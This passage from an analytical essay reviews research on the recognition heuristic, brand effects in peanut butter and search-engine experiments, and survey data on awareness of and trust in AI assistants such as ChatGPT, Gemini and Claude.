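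Pohl thinks that evaluation removes much of the theory's appeal. A person has to search her memory for reasons not to use recognition, and the heuristic was supposed to make that search unnecessary. He says this comes close to claiming that people use recognition when they have nothing better. In the joint editorial, Vitouch adds that it is circular to claim that people use the heuristic where it works without explaining how they recognise those situations. Tomlinson, Marewski and Dougherty (2011), in *Four challenges for cognitive research on the recognition heuristic*, likewise call for models that predict when a person will choose recognition over another strategy.

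The defenders' best answer is that the critics had not produced a more accurate model. Marewski and colleagues compared the heuristic with five models in which other cues could outweigh recognition. These models had adjustable settings that allowed them to match the heuristic exactly, but none predicted people's choices better. In one experiment, on political candidates, accordance with the heuristic fell from 87% to 73% when people knew something unfavourable about the candidate they recognised, so the heuristic was wrong about more than a quarter of those choices. Pachur concludes that an imperfect model is still worth keeping until someone finds a replacement.

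### Do people follow recognition where it works?

If people evaluate recognition, they should follow it more where it is a better guide. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared 43 experiments and experimental conditions and found a correlation of .57 between recognition validity and accordance. The table shows some of these results.

| What people judged | Recognition validity (α) | Accordance rate |
|---|---|---|
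| Population of US cities (younger adults) | .90 | 95% |
| Population of Swiss cities | .86 | 89% |
| Population of Swiss cities mixed with ski resorts | .72 | 75% |
| How common infectious diseases are (younger adults) | .62 | 64% |
| Distance of Swiss cities from Interlaken | .51 | 54% |
| Height of a selected set of mountains | .49 | 89% |

Infectious diseases have a low α because people hear about deadly diseases as well as common ones, and the deadliest tend to be rare. Younger adults followed recognition much less for diseases than for cities. The drop was smaller for older adults, who followed it in 96% of city pairs and 71% of disease pairs.

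When Pohl asked about distance from Interlaken, a town near the middle of Switzerland, some people nearly always said that the city they knew was farther away, and others nearly always said that the city they *didn't* know was. The overall 54% looks like guesswork, even though these people answered consistently. Both groups seem to have relied on recognition because they had little else to go on, although it was no guide to distance.

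People are much worse at judging how reliable their own recognition is. In the study of British cities by Pachur, Bröder and Marewski, participants estimated on average that recognition would be right 71% of the time, which matched the actual average. But the correlation between a person's estimate and their actual α was −.03, practically zero, so people whose recognition was unusually misleading did not tend to give lower estimates. In experiments by Pohl and by Pachur and Hertwig, people with a higher α in a given subject did not follow recognition more than people with a lower one.

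This suggests that people have a general sense of which subjects recognition is good for, but do not track how well it works for the particular options in front of them. The mountain results in the table support this. Recognition is normally a good guide to the height of large mountains, but it was no better than chance in the set Pohl used, and participants still followed it 89% of the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein suggest that people assume they are seeing a fair sample unless something makes them suspicious.

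When Pohl mixed the 20 largest Swiss cities with 20 small but famous ski resorts, accordance with the recognition heuristic fell from 89% to 75%. Participants may have taken the resorts as a warning that recognition was a poor guide to size. Someone who recognised a resort probably knew that it was famous for skiing and could discount the name. Participants had no such clue from the mountains that Pohl had chosen an unusual set.

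### What researchers agree on, and what they don't

*On the role of recognition in consumer choice* describes a consensus that the recognition heuristic explains how some people behave in some circumstances, especially when they want to save effort. Hardly anyone now argues that everybody uses it whenever they can, or that nobody uses it. Both sides of the debate also accept that accordance rates overstate how often people use it.

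Researchers still disagree about how people come to pick the name they know. Gigerenzer, Goldstein and their colleagues think that people have a collection of simple rules and select one to suit the task. Others think that a single process weighs whatever information is available, and that recognition often just gets the most weight. Andreas Glöckner and Arndt Bröder tested a model of this kind and found that it best described 77.5% of their participants, while the recognition heuristic best described at most 7.5%. But they had given participants facts about the unrecognised options as well, and the heuristic applies only when people rely on memory.

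Researchers also disagree about how much that restriction matters. Vitouch remarks that, outside quiz shows and badly prepared exams, people may seldom have to choose between a known and an unknown option with no chance to find out more. Peter Ayton and colleagues asked British students to forecast foreign football matches and let them ask for the half-time score first. When a student recognised only one team, she asked for the score about two thirds of the time, and it then largely determined which team she backed. Someone choosing between a famous AI assistant and one she has never heard of can usually look up the unfamiliar one in a minute or two. If she does, her choice will resemble these football forecasts more than the Chicago students' answers about German cities.

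## Known brands in experiments: products and search engines

People mostly buy brands they have heard of, but that doesn't show that recognition drives the choice, because buying a brand also makes it familiar. As Baker, Hutchinson and colleagues point out in *Brand Familiarity and Advertising*, people see the brands they take home more often than the ones they leave on the shelf. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing which product goes into a branded jar or which search results appear under a logo. Some then ask people which product they want, and others ask how good a product is.

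### Peanut butter in the wrong jar

In 1990 the marketing researchers Wayne Hoyer and Steven Brown tested whether people would choose a known brand over a better product. They used blind tastings to find two peanut butters of clearly different quality. Some participants then chose among three jars with brand names they had never heard of, and 59% picked the better peanut butter. Guessing would have given 33%, so people could taste the difference, though not reliably.

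Other participants had one nationally known brand among their three jars. Decision Science News' *Recognition can be stronger than perception* reports that when an unknown jar held the better peanut butter, 20% of participants chose that jar and 73% chose the known brand. When all three jars held the same peanut butter, 75% chose the known brand, only two percentage points more.

Overall, 41% of the people who had a known brand to choose from ended up with the best product, compared with the 59% who had only unknown brands. (The 41% is probably higher than 20% because some of these people had the better peanut butter in the known jar.)

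Participants made several choices in a row and tasted from the jar they picked each time, so someone who kept choosing the known brand might never have tried the better one. The name may have worked partly by stopping people from looking for something better, which is different from making them misjudge products they had tasted. The preference for the known brand also weakened as the choices went on, and participants increasingly said they were choosing by taste.

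Macdonald and Sharp (2000) repeated the experiment with a similar everyday product in *Brand awareness effects on consumer decision making*, and the known brand again dominated people's choices. This makes it more credible that people favor a brand they know. The gap between 59% and 41% is a separate finding from the peanut butter experiment alone.

The participants were being reasonable. Outside a laboratory, a jar with a national brand's label contains that brand's peanut butter, and many of them had probably eaten it for years. One spoonful in an experiment is weak evidence against that experience. Hoyer and Brown had made the labels an unreliable guide to the contents, but participants had no reason to suspect this.

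### Can other information override the name?

The recognition heuristic is non-compensatory, so nothing else a shopper knows about a famous brand should make her choose an unknown one. Oeusoonthornwattana and Shanks tested this in 2010 with chocolate, crisps, shower gel, headphones and tennis racquets. They first taught participants one fact about each of 20 well-known brands. Half of the facts were favourable and half were unfavourable, such as an animal rights group's criticism of Mars for funding animal tests. Participants had to pass a quiz on the facts before continuing.

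Participants then saw pairs of products, such as a Mars bar and a bar from the little-known brand Theo, and said which they would be more likely to buy. The researchers made the unknown product slightly cheaper because they expected that people would otherwise pick the known one nearly every time. In a second experiment, they removed the prices and asked participants to imagine spending a gift voucher.

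Thoma and Williams (2013), in *The devil you know*, thought that this procedure strongly encouraged participants to use the facts, since they had just worked to memorise them. They also objected to mixing crisps with tennis racquets, which gave people no single standard of quality to judge by. Their own version looked more like online shopping, with a star rating under each product. The products were headphones, racquets, laptops, phones and cameras. Each pair showed a famous brand beside an obscure one. Either the famous brand had five stars and the obscure one had one, or the reverse, or both had three.

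| Information about the known brand | Facts, with prices (30 people) | Facts, no prices (29 people) | Star ratings (62 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 72% | 67% | 84% |
| None, or equal ratings | 63% | 66% | 79% |
| Unfavourable | 55% | 58% | 65% |

The percentages show how often people chose the known brand. In all three experiments, they chose it less often when the information was unfavourable, though still more than half the time. Under the recognition heuristic, the information should have made no difference. In the star-rating experiment, people chose a famous one-star product over an obscure five-star one about two-thirds of the time.

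These averages reflect changes in most participants' choices, not large changes by a few. In the two experiments with facts, 39 of the 59 participants chose the known brand more often after favourable facts than after unfavourable ones. Anyone who always chose the known brand would have shown no difference, and only six people showed none, so at most six followed recognition every time in those pairs. In the British cities experiment, about half of the participants did. With star ratings, 43 of 62 people chose the famous brand more often when it had five stars than when it had one.

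But people don't always buy the product they judge to be better. Pohl and colleagues note in their editorial that Goldstein and Gigerenzer defined the heuristic for inferences, not preferences. A shopper who learns about the animal tests may choose the lesser-known Theo bar and still believe that the Mars bar tastes better. This objection applies less to the star ratings because they relate more directly to the product, although the instructions described them as a measure of popularity.

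Participants also did not buy anything, and it is easier to choose the famous laptop when the choice is hypothetical and no price is shown.

#### What the stars did to speed

Thoma and Williams also timed the choices. When people chose a famous brand, they took 2.8 seconds on average if it had one star and 2.4 seconds if both products had three. They evidently noticed the bad rating, even when they then ignored it or gave it less weight than the brand.

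Thoma and Williams suggest that recognition comes first and produces a quick choice unless something counts against it. They note that a bad rating lowered the famous brand's share of choices by 14 percentage points, while a good one raised it by only five. If recognition were just one cue among several, they argue, good ratings should have mattered more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people already chose the famous brand 79% of the time when ratings were equal, which left its share less room to rise than to fall. People also tend to give bad news more weight than good news.

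Other evidence also supports the idea that a name matters most at an early stage. Marketing researchers often assume that a shopper first narrows the field to a handful of products and then compares those. Coates, Butler and Berry found that showing people familiar brand names beforehand made them more likely to consider those brands, but not more likely to choose them. An experiment that shows only two products leaves out the first stage, because the unknown brand is already on the shortlist.

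#### Was the famous brand really better?

Choosing the famous brand is reasonable if famous brands are usually better. Thoma and Williams looked up the products in their study on Amazon's British site and found customer ratings for both brands in 14 of the 30 pairs. The famous brand had the higher rating in 13 of those 14. If customer ratings measure quality, recognition validity for those pairs was about .93.

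The other 16 pairs had no usable comparison. Amazon ratings may also be a poor measure of quality, because customers know which brand they are rating and a famous name may make them more generous. To find out whether recognition leads people to better products, researchers need a measure of quality that the name can't influence, such as Hoyer and Brown's blind tastings.

Blind tastings can also show how people respond when they get that kind of evidence themselves. Chicago Booth Review's *If you give people objective product information, will they switch?* (2017) describes tests in which Bart Bronnenberg, Robert Sanders and a colleague gave supermarket shoppers branded and store-brand ice cream, yogurt and cookies without saying which was which. Beforehand, 44% of the shoppers predicted they would choose the store brand, but a large majority chose it.

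Their shopping changed too, but only briefly. The store brand had made up 8% of their purchases in the category they tested. That share rose by 15 percentage points in the week after the tasting, but the gain shrank to 8 points over the next three weeks and to 2 points between the second and fifth months. One good experience with an unfamiliar product can outweigh a well-known name, but most of these shoppers seem to have returned to their old habits.

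### The same search results under four names

A label can also change how good a product seems while someone is using it. The University at Buffalo's *Advertising Shapes Consumers' Views of Grocery Products* (1994) describes tastings in which researchers secretly switched the packages of national brands and store brands. People rated a product higher when they believed it was the national brand. When both products were presented as national brands, people rated them about equally, so the food can't have differed much.

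Jansen, Zhang and colleagues did something similar with search engines. They had noticed that a few engines attracted most of the traffic, although tests found little difference in quality. In earlier surveys, nearly 14% of people had given popularity as a reason for choosing an engine, with comments such as "Google, who doesn't!" Their study is the closest precedent for the question about AI assistants, because search engines also answer questions and their users also have trouble judging the quality of the answers.

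The researchers took four queries from a real search log: camping in Mexico, laser removal, manufactured homes and techno music. They ran each one on Google, saved the first page of results and removed everything that identified Google. They then put the same results under the logo and page design of Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft's MSN Live Search and an in-house engine that nobody outside the laboratory would have known.

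Each of 32 participants, aged 18 to 25, worked through all four queries, with a different engine's branding on each. They searched as they normally would, thinking aloud, and afterwards visited and judged every page they had skipped. Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2008), in *The Effect of Brand on the Evaluation of IT System Performance*, give the average relevance ratings, on a scale from 0 (nothing relevant) to 1 (everything relevant):

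| Query | Yahoo! | Google | MSN | In-house engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping in Mexico | .39 | .26 | .44 | .35 |
| Laser removal | .29 | .25 | .29 | .31 |
| Manufactured home | .55 | .69 | .30 | .26 |
| Techno music | .44 | .27 | .34 | .37 |
| **Average** | **.42** | **.36** | **.34** | **.32** |

The paper's headline figure is a 25% difference between the best- and worst-rated engines. Yahoo!'s rating was about 15% above the overall average and the in-house engine's was about 10% below it, which adds up to 25%. People judged nine or ten more results in every hundred to be relevant when the page said Yahoo! than when it named the in-house engine.

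The unknown engine came last, but the rest of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that fame raises ratings. All but one of the participants used Google and only ten used Yahoo!, yet Yahoo! came first. The in-house engine beat Google on three of the four queries. Without the manufactured-home query, Google's average falls to .26, the lowest of the four, and the in-house engine's rises to .34.

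Chance could easily produce a pattern like this. If the researchers balanced the design evenly, only eight people saw each combination of query and engine. Nobody saw the same query under two names, so differences between one person's ratings of Google and Yahoo! also reflect the search topics, such as camping and music. Jansen and colleagues report that they found no statistically significant difference between the engines, but they still conclude that branding has a dramatic effect, which is more than their test supports.

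The researchers also calculated the ratings using only the links that participants had looked at during the search. MSN came first with .71, followed by Google (.69), Yahoo! (.67) and the unknown in-house engine (.64). The order of the famous engines reversed, which again suggests that the differences between them were mostly noise. The in-house engine came last both times, though by a small margin.

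The experiment, a laboratory study with 32 participants, appears in several publications, which can make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Jansen, Zhang and Zhang presented an early version at a conference in 2007. *Brand and its effect on user perception of search engine performance*, a journal article by Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2009), concludes that the effect of brand varied with the subject of the search. It adds that people seemed to trust the major engines and to be more engaged when they used a lesser-known one. If that is right, a famous name might make people less careful as well as more generous.

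#### A second test with an invented engine

Bailey, Thomas and Hawking found no clear effect of brand name in *Does brandname influence perceived search result quality?* They compared results labelled Google with results labelled Yahoo! in one experiment, and Yahoo! with WebKumara, a name they had made up, in another. According to Zhang, Jansen and Mattila (2012), in *A branding model for web search engines*, people showed no significant preference for either label, even when one of the names was unknown to them.

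Neither this experiment nor the earlier one found a significant difference, so the two may not conflict, although Zhang and colleagues treat them as if they do. They suggest that Bailey's participants were less affected because they saw only a name, without the logo and colours. If they are right, this would matter for AI assistants, which people usually use inside a company's own app. Neither result rules out a modest effect, which a small study could easily miss.

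There is also reason to expect a stronger effect for some questions put to an AI assistant. Participants in the search experiments judged relevance, and anyone can open a page and see whether it is about camping in Mexico. The woman who asked about her desk can see that the answer is about desks and taxes, but she can't tell from it whether it is right, so she has more reason to rely on the assistant's brand name.

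### Recognition or reputation?

Even a large and reliable brand effect wouldn't show that people had used recognition, because participants probably also had opinions of Yahoo!, the national peanut butter brand, and the Apple and Sony headphones in the star-rating experiment.

Recognition is all or nothing, so in the search engine ratings it can only separate the engines a participant knew from the one she didn't. Yet the ratings of Yahoo! and MSN, two major engines, differed by .08, while those of MSN and the unknown engine differed by .02. Unless these gaps are due to chance, something other than recognition must account for most of the famous 25%.

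Zhang and colleagues surveyed 207 people to try to separate the parts of a search engine brand's influence. They distinguished what people knew and thought about a search engine from their relationship with it, meaning their satisfaction and trust. Satisfaction and trust were both directly related to how well people thought the engine performed, satisfaction more strongly. Knowledge of the brand was related to perceived performance only indirectly, through satisfaction and trust.

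This suggests that experience matters more than a well-known name. But a survey can't show which came first. People who think an engine gives good results will naturally say they are satisfied with it, so the two answers may reflect nearly the same opinion.

An experiment could better isolate the effect of recognition by making a name familiar without giving it a reputation. Researchers could show half of the participants the name WebKumara several times during an unrelated task, without saying what it is. Later, all participants would rate the same search results under that name. If those who had seen the name before gave higher ratings, the likely cause would be recognition or the ease of reading a familiar word, since they would have no existing opinion of WebKumara.

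Newell and Shanks made invented company names familiar in much this way, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein's objection to their experiment would apply here too. People who have seen a name only in a laboratory know that an experimenter put it there, whereas they may have heard of a name elsewhere because the product is good. But people nearly always have opinions about the names they learn outside the laboratory. Researchers who use famous brands therefore measure the effects of reputation along with those of recognition, while those who use invented names study recognition without reputation, which is rare in everyday life.

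## Does a well-known name make people choose and trust an AI assistant?

The recognition heuristic applies to a choice between two assistants only if a person has heard of one and not the other. Among Americans who already use AI, this is now rare when the choice is between the two biggest names, but still common when one of the assistants is small. Surveys can show how often this happens, why people say they chose an assistant and whether they trust it, but not what they would have thought of the same answers under another name.

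### How often people know only one of two names

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou, who works for the AI marketing company Profound, recruited them through an online panel. Nearly all had heard of ChatGPT (98.9%) and Gemini (95.8%), but fewer than half had heard of Perplexity (46.8%), an assistant built around web search.

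To estimate how many people know exactly one of two names, we can add those who know only the first to those who know only the second. If hearing of one name makes a person neither more nor less likely to have heard of the other, the sums are:

ChatGPT and Gemini: (.989 × .042) + (.011 × .958) = .052, or about 5%

ChatGPT and Perplexity: (.989 × .532) + (.011 × .468) = .531, or about 53%

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because someone who follows AI news will tend to know both names. But it makes little difference when one of the names is ChatGPT, because almost everyone knows it. However the two groups overlap, the share who know exactly one name must be between 52% and 54% for ChatGPT and Perplexity, and between 3% and 5% for ChatGPT and Gemini. The assumption matters much more for two lesser-known names. For Perplexity and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, assuming independence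 gives 50%, but the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 91%.

The last column of this table shows the same calculation for the other assistants in Zou's survey. A person's main assistant is the one they use for most of their tasks.

| Assistant | Heard of it | Used it in past month | Main assistant | Know exactly one of it and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% | – |
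| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 5% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% | 22% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% | 23% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 32% |
| Perplexity | 46.8% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% | 55% |

A typical respondent had heard of about six of these eight assistants. For such a person, the heuristic could apply to 6 × 2 = 12 of the 28 possible pairs, or 43%, because they know exactly one name in each. But people don't choose between random pairs of assistants. Far more of them use ChatGPT and Gemini than any other assistant, and the heuristic almost never applies to that pair.

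Someone who has never heard of Perplexity may open ChatGPT, the only assistant she knows, without comparing it with anything. To use the recognition heuristic, she would have to come across Perplexity's name, perhaps in an app store, and infer that ChatGPT is more accurate because she recognizes it.

The heuristic could apply to more people a year earlier, in a survey that wasn't limited to AI users. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. In Denmark, 79% had heard of ChatGPT and 36% of Gemini. Even if everyone who had heard of Gemini had also heard of ChatGPT, 43% had heard of ChatGPT but not Gemini. In the United States, 73% had heard of ChatGPT and 13% of Claude, so at least 60% had heard of ChatGPT but not Claude.

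Between 2024 and 2025, average awareness across the six countries rose from 54% to 73% for ChatGPT and from 17% to 50% for Gemini, narrowing the gap between the two biggest names. These averages imply that at least 37% of people knew exactly one of the two in 2024, and at least 23% in 2025. But many respondents weren't choosing an assistant. In 2025, 39% did not say they had ever used generative AI, and only 34% used it weekly.

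The recognition heuristic is more likely to explain which assistant people tried first, when many had heard only of ChatGPT, than which one they use now.

### Why people say they chose ChatGPT

For *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, a report by the British consumer organisation Which?, the research firm Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. Just over half used AI tools to search for products, services or advice in their personal lives. 47% of all adults had used ChatGPT for searching, compared with 22% for Gemini, 21% for Copilot and 18% for Meta AI.

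Among ChatGPT's users, 46% said they started using it because it was well known, and 28% cited the quality of its results. Respondents could give several reasons, but at least 18% of ChatGPT's users must have cited its being well known and not the quality of its results. The most common reason for using every tool was that it was free.

This is the most direct evidence that fame affects the choice of an assistant, but "because it was well known" could mean several things. One person may have heard of no assistant except ChatGPT, and another may have assumed it was good because everybody used it. A third may have wanted to see why it was getting so much attention, and 37% of ChatGPT's users did say they were simply curious. The survey had no question about whether people had inferred from recognition alone that ChatGPT was better. People may also misremember why they first tried a product,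 particularly if it was two years ago.

People's reasons for using other assistants had less to do with fame. Among Copilot's users, 34% had started because they used it at work, and about a quarter of Gemini's and Meta AI's users said it was the default in an app they already had. Quality was not a leading reason for any tool. Among ChatGPT's users, 29% cited it, as did a similar share of DeepSeek's users, 20% of Copilot's, and 19% of Meta AI's.

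Among people who did not use ChatGPT, 15% said they had never heard of it and 20% said they didn't know enough about it. Not knowing a name clearly keeps some people from using a product, whether or not people use recognition to judge accuracy.

Which? also found that 37% of ChatGPT's users, or about one UK adult in six, searched with no other AI tool, compared with 9% to 11% of the users of Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. People who search only with ChatGPT can't compare its results with a rival's from their own experience, so if it was the wrong choice for them, they are unlikely to find out by using it.

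#### What recognition can't explain

In Zou's data, recognition leaves much of people's choice of main assistant unexplained. Awareness of ChatGPT and Gemini differed by only three percentage points, yet more than twice as many people used ChatGPT as their main assistant. About the same share of respondents had heard of Claude, Copilot and Meta AI, but Claude was the main assistant for 7.0% of respondents and Meta AI for 0.6%. Someone who has heard of two assistants must choose between them on some basis other than recognition.

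That basis might be fluency, if people recognise the name ChatGPT faster than the name Gemini. Neither survey timed recognition, so neither can test this. It might also be habit, or the work a person wants done. Few people used Claude as their main assistant overall, but it was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, compared with 39% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. If programmers chose mainly by fame, Claude's share should have been much smaller.

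About four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task.

Most people may be judging AI on speed and ease of use rather than accuracy. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey of nine countries in which 64% of respondents said they used AI because it gave faster and easier answers, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. The survey question compared AI with alternatives such as search engines, not one assistant with another, but the results suggest that many people start using an assistant without first asking which is the most accurate. A person could apply the recognition heuristic to ease of use instead of accuracy and infer that a famous assistant is easier to use, but that would not tell her whether its answers are right.

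### Trust among people who have heard of the name

ChatGPT usually ranks first in surveys of trust in AI assistants. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 29% of respondents across six countries said they trusted it, compared with 18% for Gemini, 12% for Copilot and 3% for Claude. These results are consistent with people trusting the names they know, but don't prove it.

But these figures are shares of everyone surveyed, including people who had never heard of the assistant and so had no opinion of it. Only 7% had heard of Claude, so its trust score could not have been higher than 7% even if all of them had trusted it. The Reuters Institute warns that low awareness is the main reason for the low figures.

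Dividing the share of people who trust an assistant by the share who have heard of it gives a fairer comparison. For ChatGPT, that is 29% ÷ 73%, or about 40%.

| Assistant | Heard of it | Trust it (everyone) | Trust it (those who have heard of it) | Distrust it (those who have heard of it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73% | 29% | 40% | 23% |
| Gemini | 50% | 18% | 36% | 22% |
| Meta AI | 46% | 12% | 26% | 33% |
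| Copilot | 32% | 12% | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Grok | 15% | 4% | 27% | 40% |
| Claude | 7% | 3% | 43% | 14% |

Most of ChatGPT's lead in trust disappears when we count only people who know each assistant's name. Across these seven assistants, the correlation between awareness and trust is .97 among all respondents but only .21 among people who know the name. With so few assistants, a correlation of .21 could easily be due to chance.

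The figures for the smaller assistants are rough because the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers. Claude's 43% could be anything from 33% to 54% before rounding. The groups of people behind the figures also differ. In mid-2025, someone who had heard of Claude was probably more interested in AI than someone who had heard only of ChatGPT, and may have been readier to trust any assistant. To remove that difference, researchers would have to compare how the same people rated both assistants.

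A name can become known without becoming trusted, as happened with Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok. More people had heard of Meta AI than of Copilot, but a smaller share of them trusted it. DeepSeek became known through coverage of its R1 model in January 2025. Grok, the assistant on the social network X, often made headlines for its failures, including answers that praised Hitler. Among people who had heard of DeepSeek or Grok, 40% distrusted it. This fits the view that people consider what they know about a name, not just whether they recognize it, as they do with Bernard Madoff's.

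Of the six countries, Argentina had the fewest people who had heard of ChatGPT (68%) and the most who trusted it (37%). More than half of the Argentines who had heard of it therefore trusted it. In the UK, 73% had heard of it and 20% trusted it, or about 27% of those who knew the name, so unfamiliarity with the name doesn't explain the low trust there. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, and Argentines were more positive about AI in general.

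### Users trust their assistants more than non-users do

Trust differs much more between users and non-users than between well-known assistants. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of people who used AI chatbots trusted news from them, compared with 17% of non-users. According to Simon, 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. These figures describe AI in general, so they don't measure the effect of a particular name.

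Which? asked people how far they trusted the answers of the particular assistant they used, which is close to asking about accuracy. Between 70% and 72% of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot users trusted theirs a fair amount or a lot, compared with 60% of Meta AI users. ChatGPT's users were no more trusting than Gemini's or Copilot's, even though more than twice as many people searched with ChatGPT as with either of those two.

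These results depend partly on the wording. When Which? asked the same group about AI search tools in general, only 47% trusted them to a reasonable or great extent. This may be because people think their own tool is better than most, but the two questions also had different answer options. Another 35% trusted them "to some extent", some of whom might have said "a fair amount" if that had been an option.

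#### Trusting an assistant without using it

People who have heard of an assistant but don't use it are more useful than its users for studying the effect of its name, because they have less experience of its answers. Zou asked respondents which providers they trusted most. Of the people who had heard of Gemini but didn't use it, 60% put it in their top three, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. Among Claude's users, 76% put it in their top three.

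Zou suggests that ChatGPT and Gemini benefit from the brand recognition of OpenAI and Google, but recognition in the strict sense can't explain the gap between 60% and 41%, because everyone in these three groups had heard of the assistant in question. The gap must come from something more, such as reputation, which could include an opinion of Google formed over years of using its other products. Some of these people may also have used the assistant, since the survey recorded use in the past month and a "non-user" could have tried it before then.

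The lead is also smaller than it seems. Someone who picked three names at random from the six she had heard of would include any given name half the time. Non-users picked ChatGPT only slightly more often than that, and Gemini a little more often still.

Zou also introduces trust as a belief about which provider will handle sensitive information responsibly, so the question was not about accuracy. A person may think that Google gives excellent answers but collects too much data about her. She might therefore rank Gemini low without doubting its answers, or rank Claude high without believing what it tells her about tax.

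Zou concludes that smaller assistants have to earn trust through use, citing the 35-point gap between Claude's users and non-users. But people are more likely to choose an assistant they already trust, so the gap may reflect trust that came before use. Of every 100 respondents, about 79 had heard of Claude, of whom 34 used it and 45 did not. About 26 of the users and 19 of the non-users put it in their top three.

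The survey could have given the same result even if using Claude never changed anyone's mind about trusting it. This would happen if 26 of the 45 people who already trusted Claude had started using it (58%), compared with 8 of the 34 who didn't trust it (24%). People who trusted Claude would then have been about two and a half times as likely to start using it, which is plausible. Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't separate the two explanations, and that researchers would need to follow people over time or give some of them an assistant to try.

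ChatGPT also had a gap of 24 points, so about 78% of its users put it in their top three, slightly more than the 76% for Claude. This gap is hard to reconcile with Zou's statement that the reputations of the big assistants roughly match or exceed their users' experience. Use and trust go together for ChatGPT as well as for the less famous Claude.

Among people in Zou's comparison who had experience with both assistants in a pair, 59% ranked Claude above ChatGPT, 66% ranked Claude above Gemini, and 60% ranked ChatGPT above Gemini. So people who knew both products tended to prefer Claude, the less famous name. But these people are not typical. Most Americans who use AI have used ChatGPT, whereas those who also use Claude have looked for a second assistant, perhaps because they were unhappy with the first.

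### When reputation doesn't predict trust

In a smaller study, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) tried to measure reputation separately from other reasons for trusting ChatGPT. They surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. The students rated ChatGPT on seven qualities, including expertise, ease of use and reputation, and said how much they trusted it overall. The researchers then tested which ratings predicted overall trust.

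Perceived expertise and ethical risk were the strongest predictors of students' trust in ChatGPT. Reputation had no statistically significant effect. How often students used ChatGPT mattered more than how familiar they were with language models. On a scale from 1 to 5, students who used it more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43, and the others gave it 2.85. The average ratings were nearly the same for students with high familiarity (3.21) and low familiarity (3.25).

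In interviews, students described how their own checks had changed their minds. One postgraduate had begun to rely on ChatGPT for gathering information, but stopped trusting it for more complex work after he found that the references it gave didn't exist. Another student's trust grew because the answers he checked were accurate or close to it. Both learned from particular answers, which gave them information they couldn't get from a name alone.

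This is evidence against a strong effect of reputation, but it doesn't test recognition, because every student rated ChatGPT, and a name they all know can't explain why some trust it more than others. Reputation may also increase trust by making ChatGPT seem more expert, in which case an analysis that includes both ratings may show an effect of expertise and none of reputation. With 115 people and seven overlapping ratings, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

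### The same answer under different names

Researchers could settle much of this by showing people the same answer under different assistants' names and asking how likely it is to be correct. A limited search found no such experiment with human judges, although one may exist. The search engine studies came closer to this design than any survey of AI users does.

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, ran the study that comes closest to testing this. In July 2023 they recruited 606 people and showed each one four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. For each participant, two of the texts were the openings of Wikipedia articles and two were articles of similar length written by ChatGPT.

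The researchers also varied how the texts looked. About a third of the participants saw all four in ChatGPT's interface, a third in Wikipedia's, and a third as plain text, so some people read the same words in ChatGPT's interface that others read without branding. After answering two questions to check that they had read the text, participants rated its credibility.

Participants gave similar ratings whichever interface they saw. They rated texts written by ChatGPT about as competent and trustworthy as Wikipedia's, but found them clearer and more engaging. The study was large enough to detect a fairly small effect, so this result is stronger evidence than a null result from a few dozen people would be.

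The study by Huschens and colleagues still doesn't settle whether a well-known name makes people choose and trust an AI assistant, because it compared ChatGPT with a trusted encyclopedia and with no source, but not with an obscure assistant. The texts covered familiar subjects and had no major errors. At least after the first text, participants knew they would be asked about what they had read, so they may have concentrated on the content. A name may matter more for a question like the one about the desk. ChatGPT was also only eight months old, so its name may have meant less to people then.

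Other experiments show that a label can change how people judge the same text, but the labels were "human" and "AI", not the names of assistants. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people rated their trust in health information on a five-point scale. Text written by a language model averaged 3.92 when labeled as human-written and 3.78 when labeled as AI-written. Human-written text averaged 3.67 and 3.56 with those labels, respectively. The actual author affected trust more than the label did, and people trusted the AI's text more even when they weren't told that an AI had written it.

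*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports a larger gap. Participants read comments labelled as written by a human, an AI or both, and some of the comments contained faulty reasoning. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified their label, average reported trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human and 2.88 for those labelled as AI. The labels did not significantly change how confident people were in their own judgements of the comments.

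*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested the effect of real assistants' names, but with AI models as the judges. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated one another's answers under true and false labels. A preference score for Claude's answers fell from 60% when they were labeled correctly to about 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's, although Gemini was much better known to the public than Claude in 2025. There is no good reason to assume that the more famous name would also reduce people's trust, because language models don't come to know brand names as people do.

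In the health experiment, changing the label moved trust by about 0.15 points, roughly a quarter of the normal spread between ratings. If each person rated one answer under one assistant's name, researchers would need about 280 people per name to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Changing the assistant's name could well have a smaller effect than changing the label from "human" to "AI", and a smaller effect would take more people to detect.

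## From trusting an assistant to believing a wrong answer

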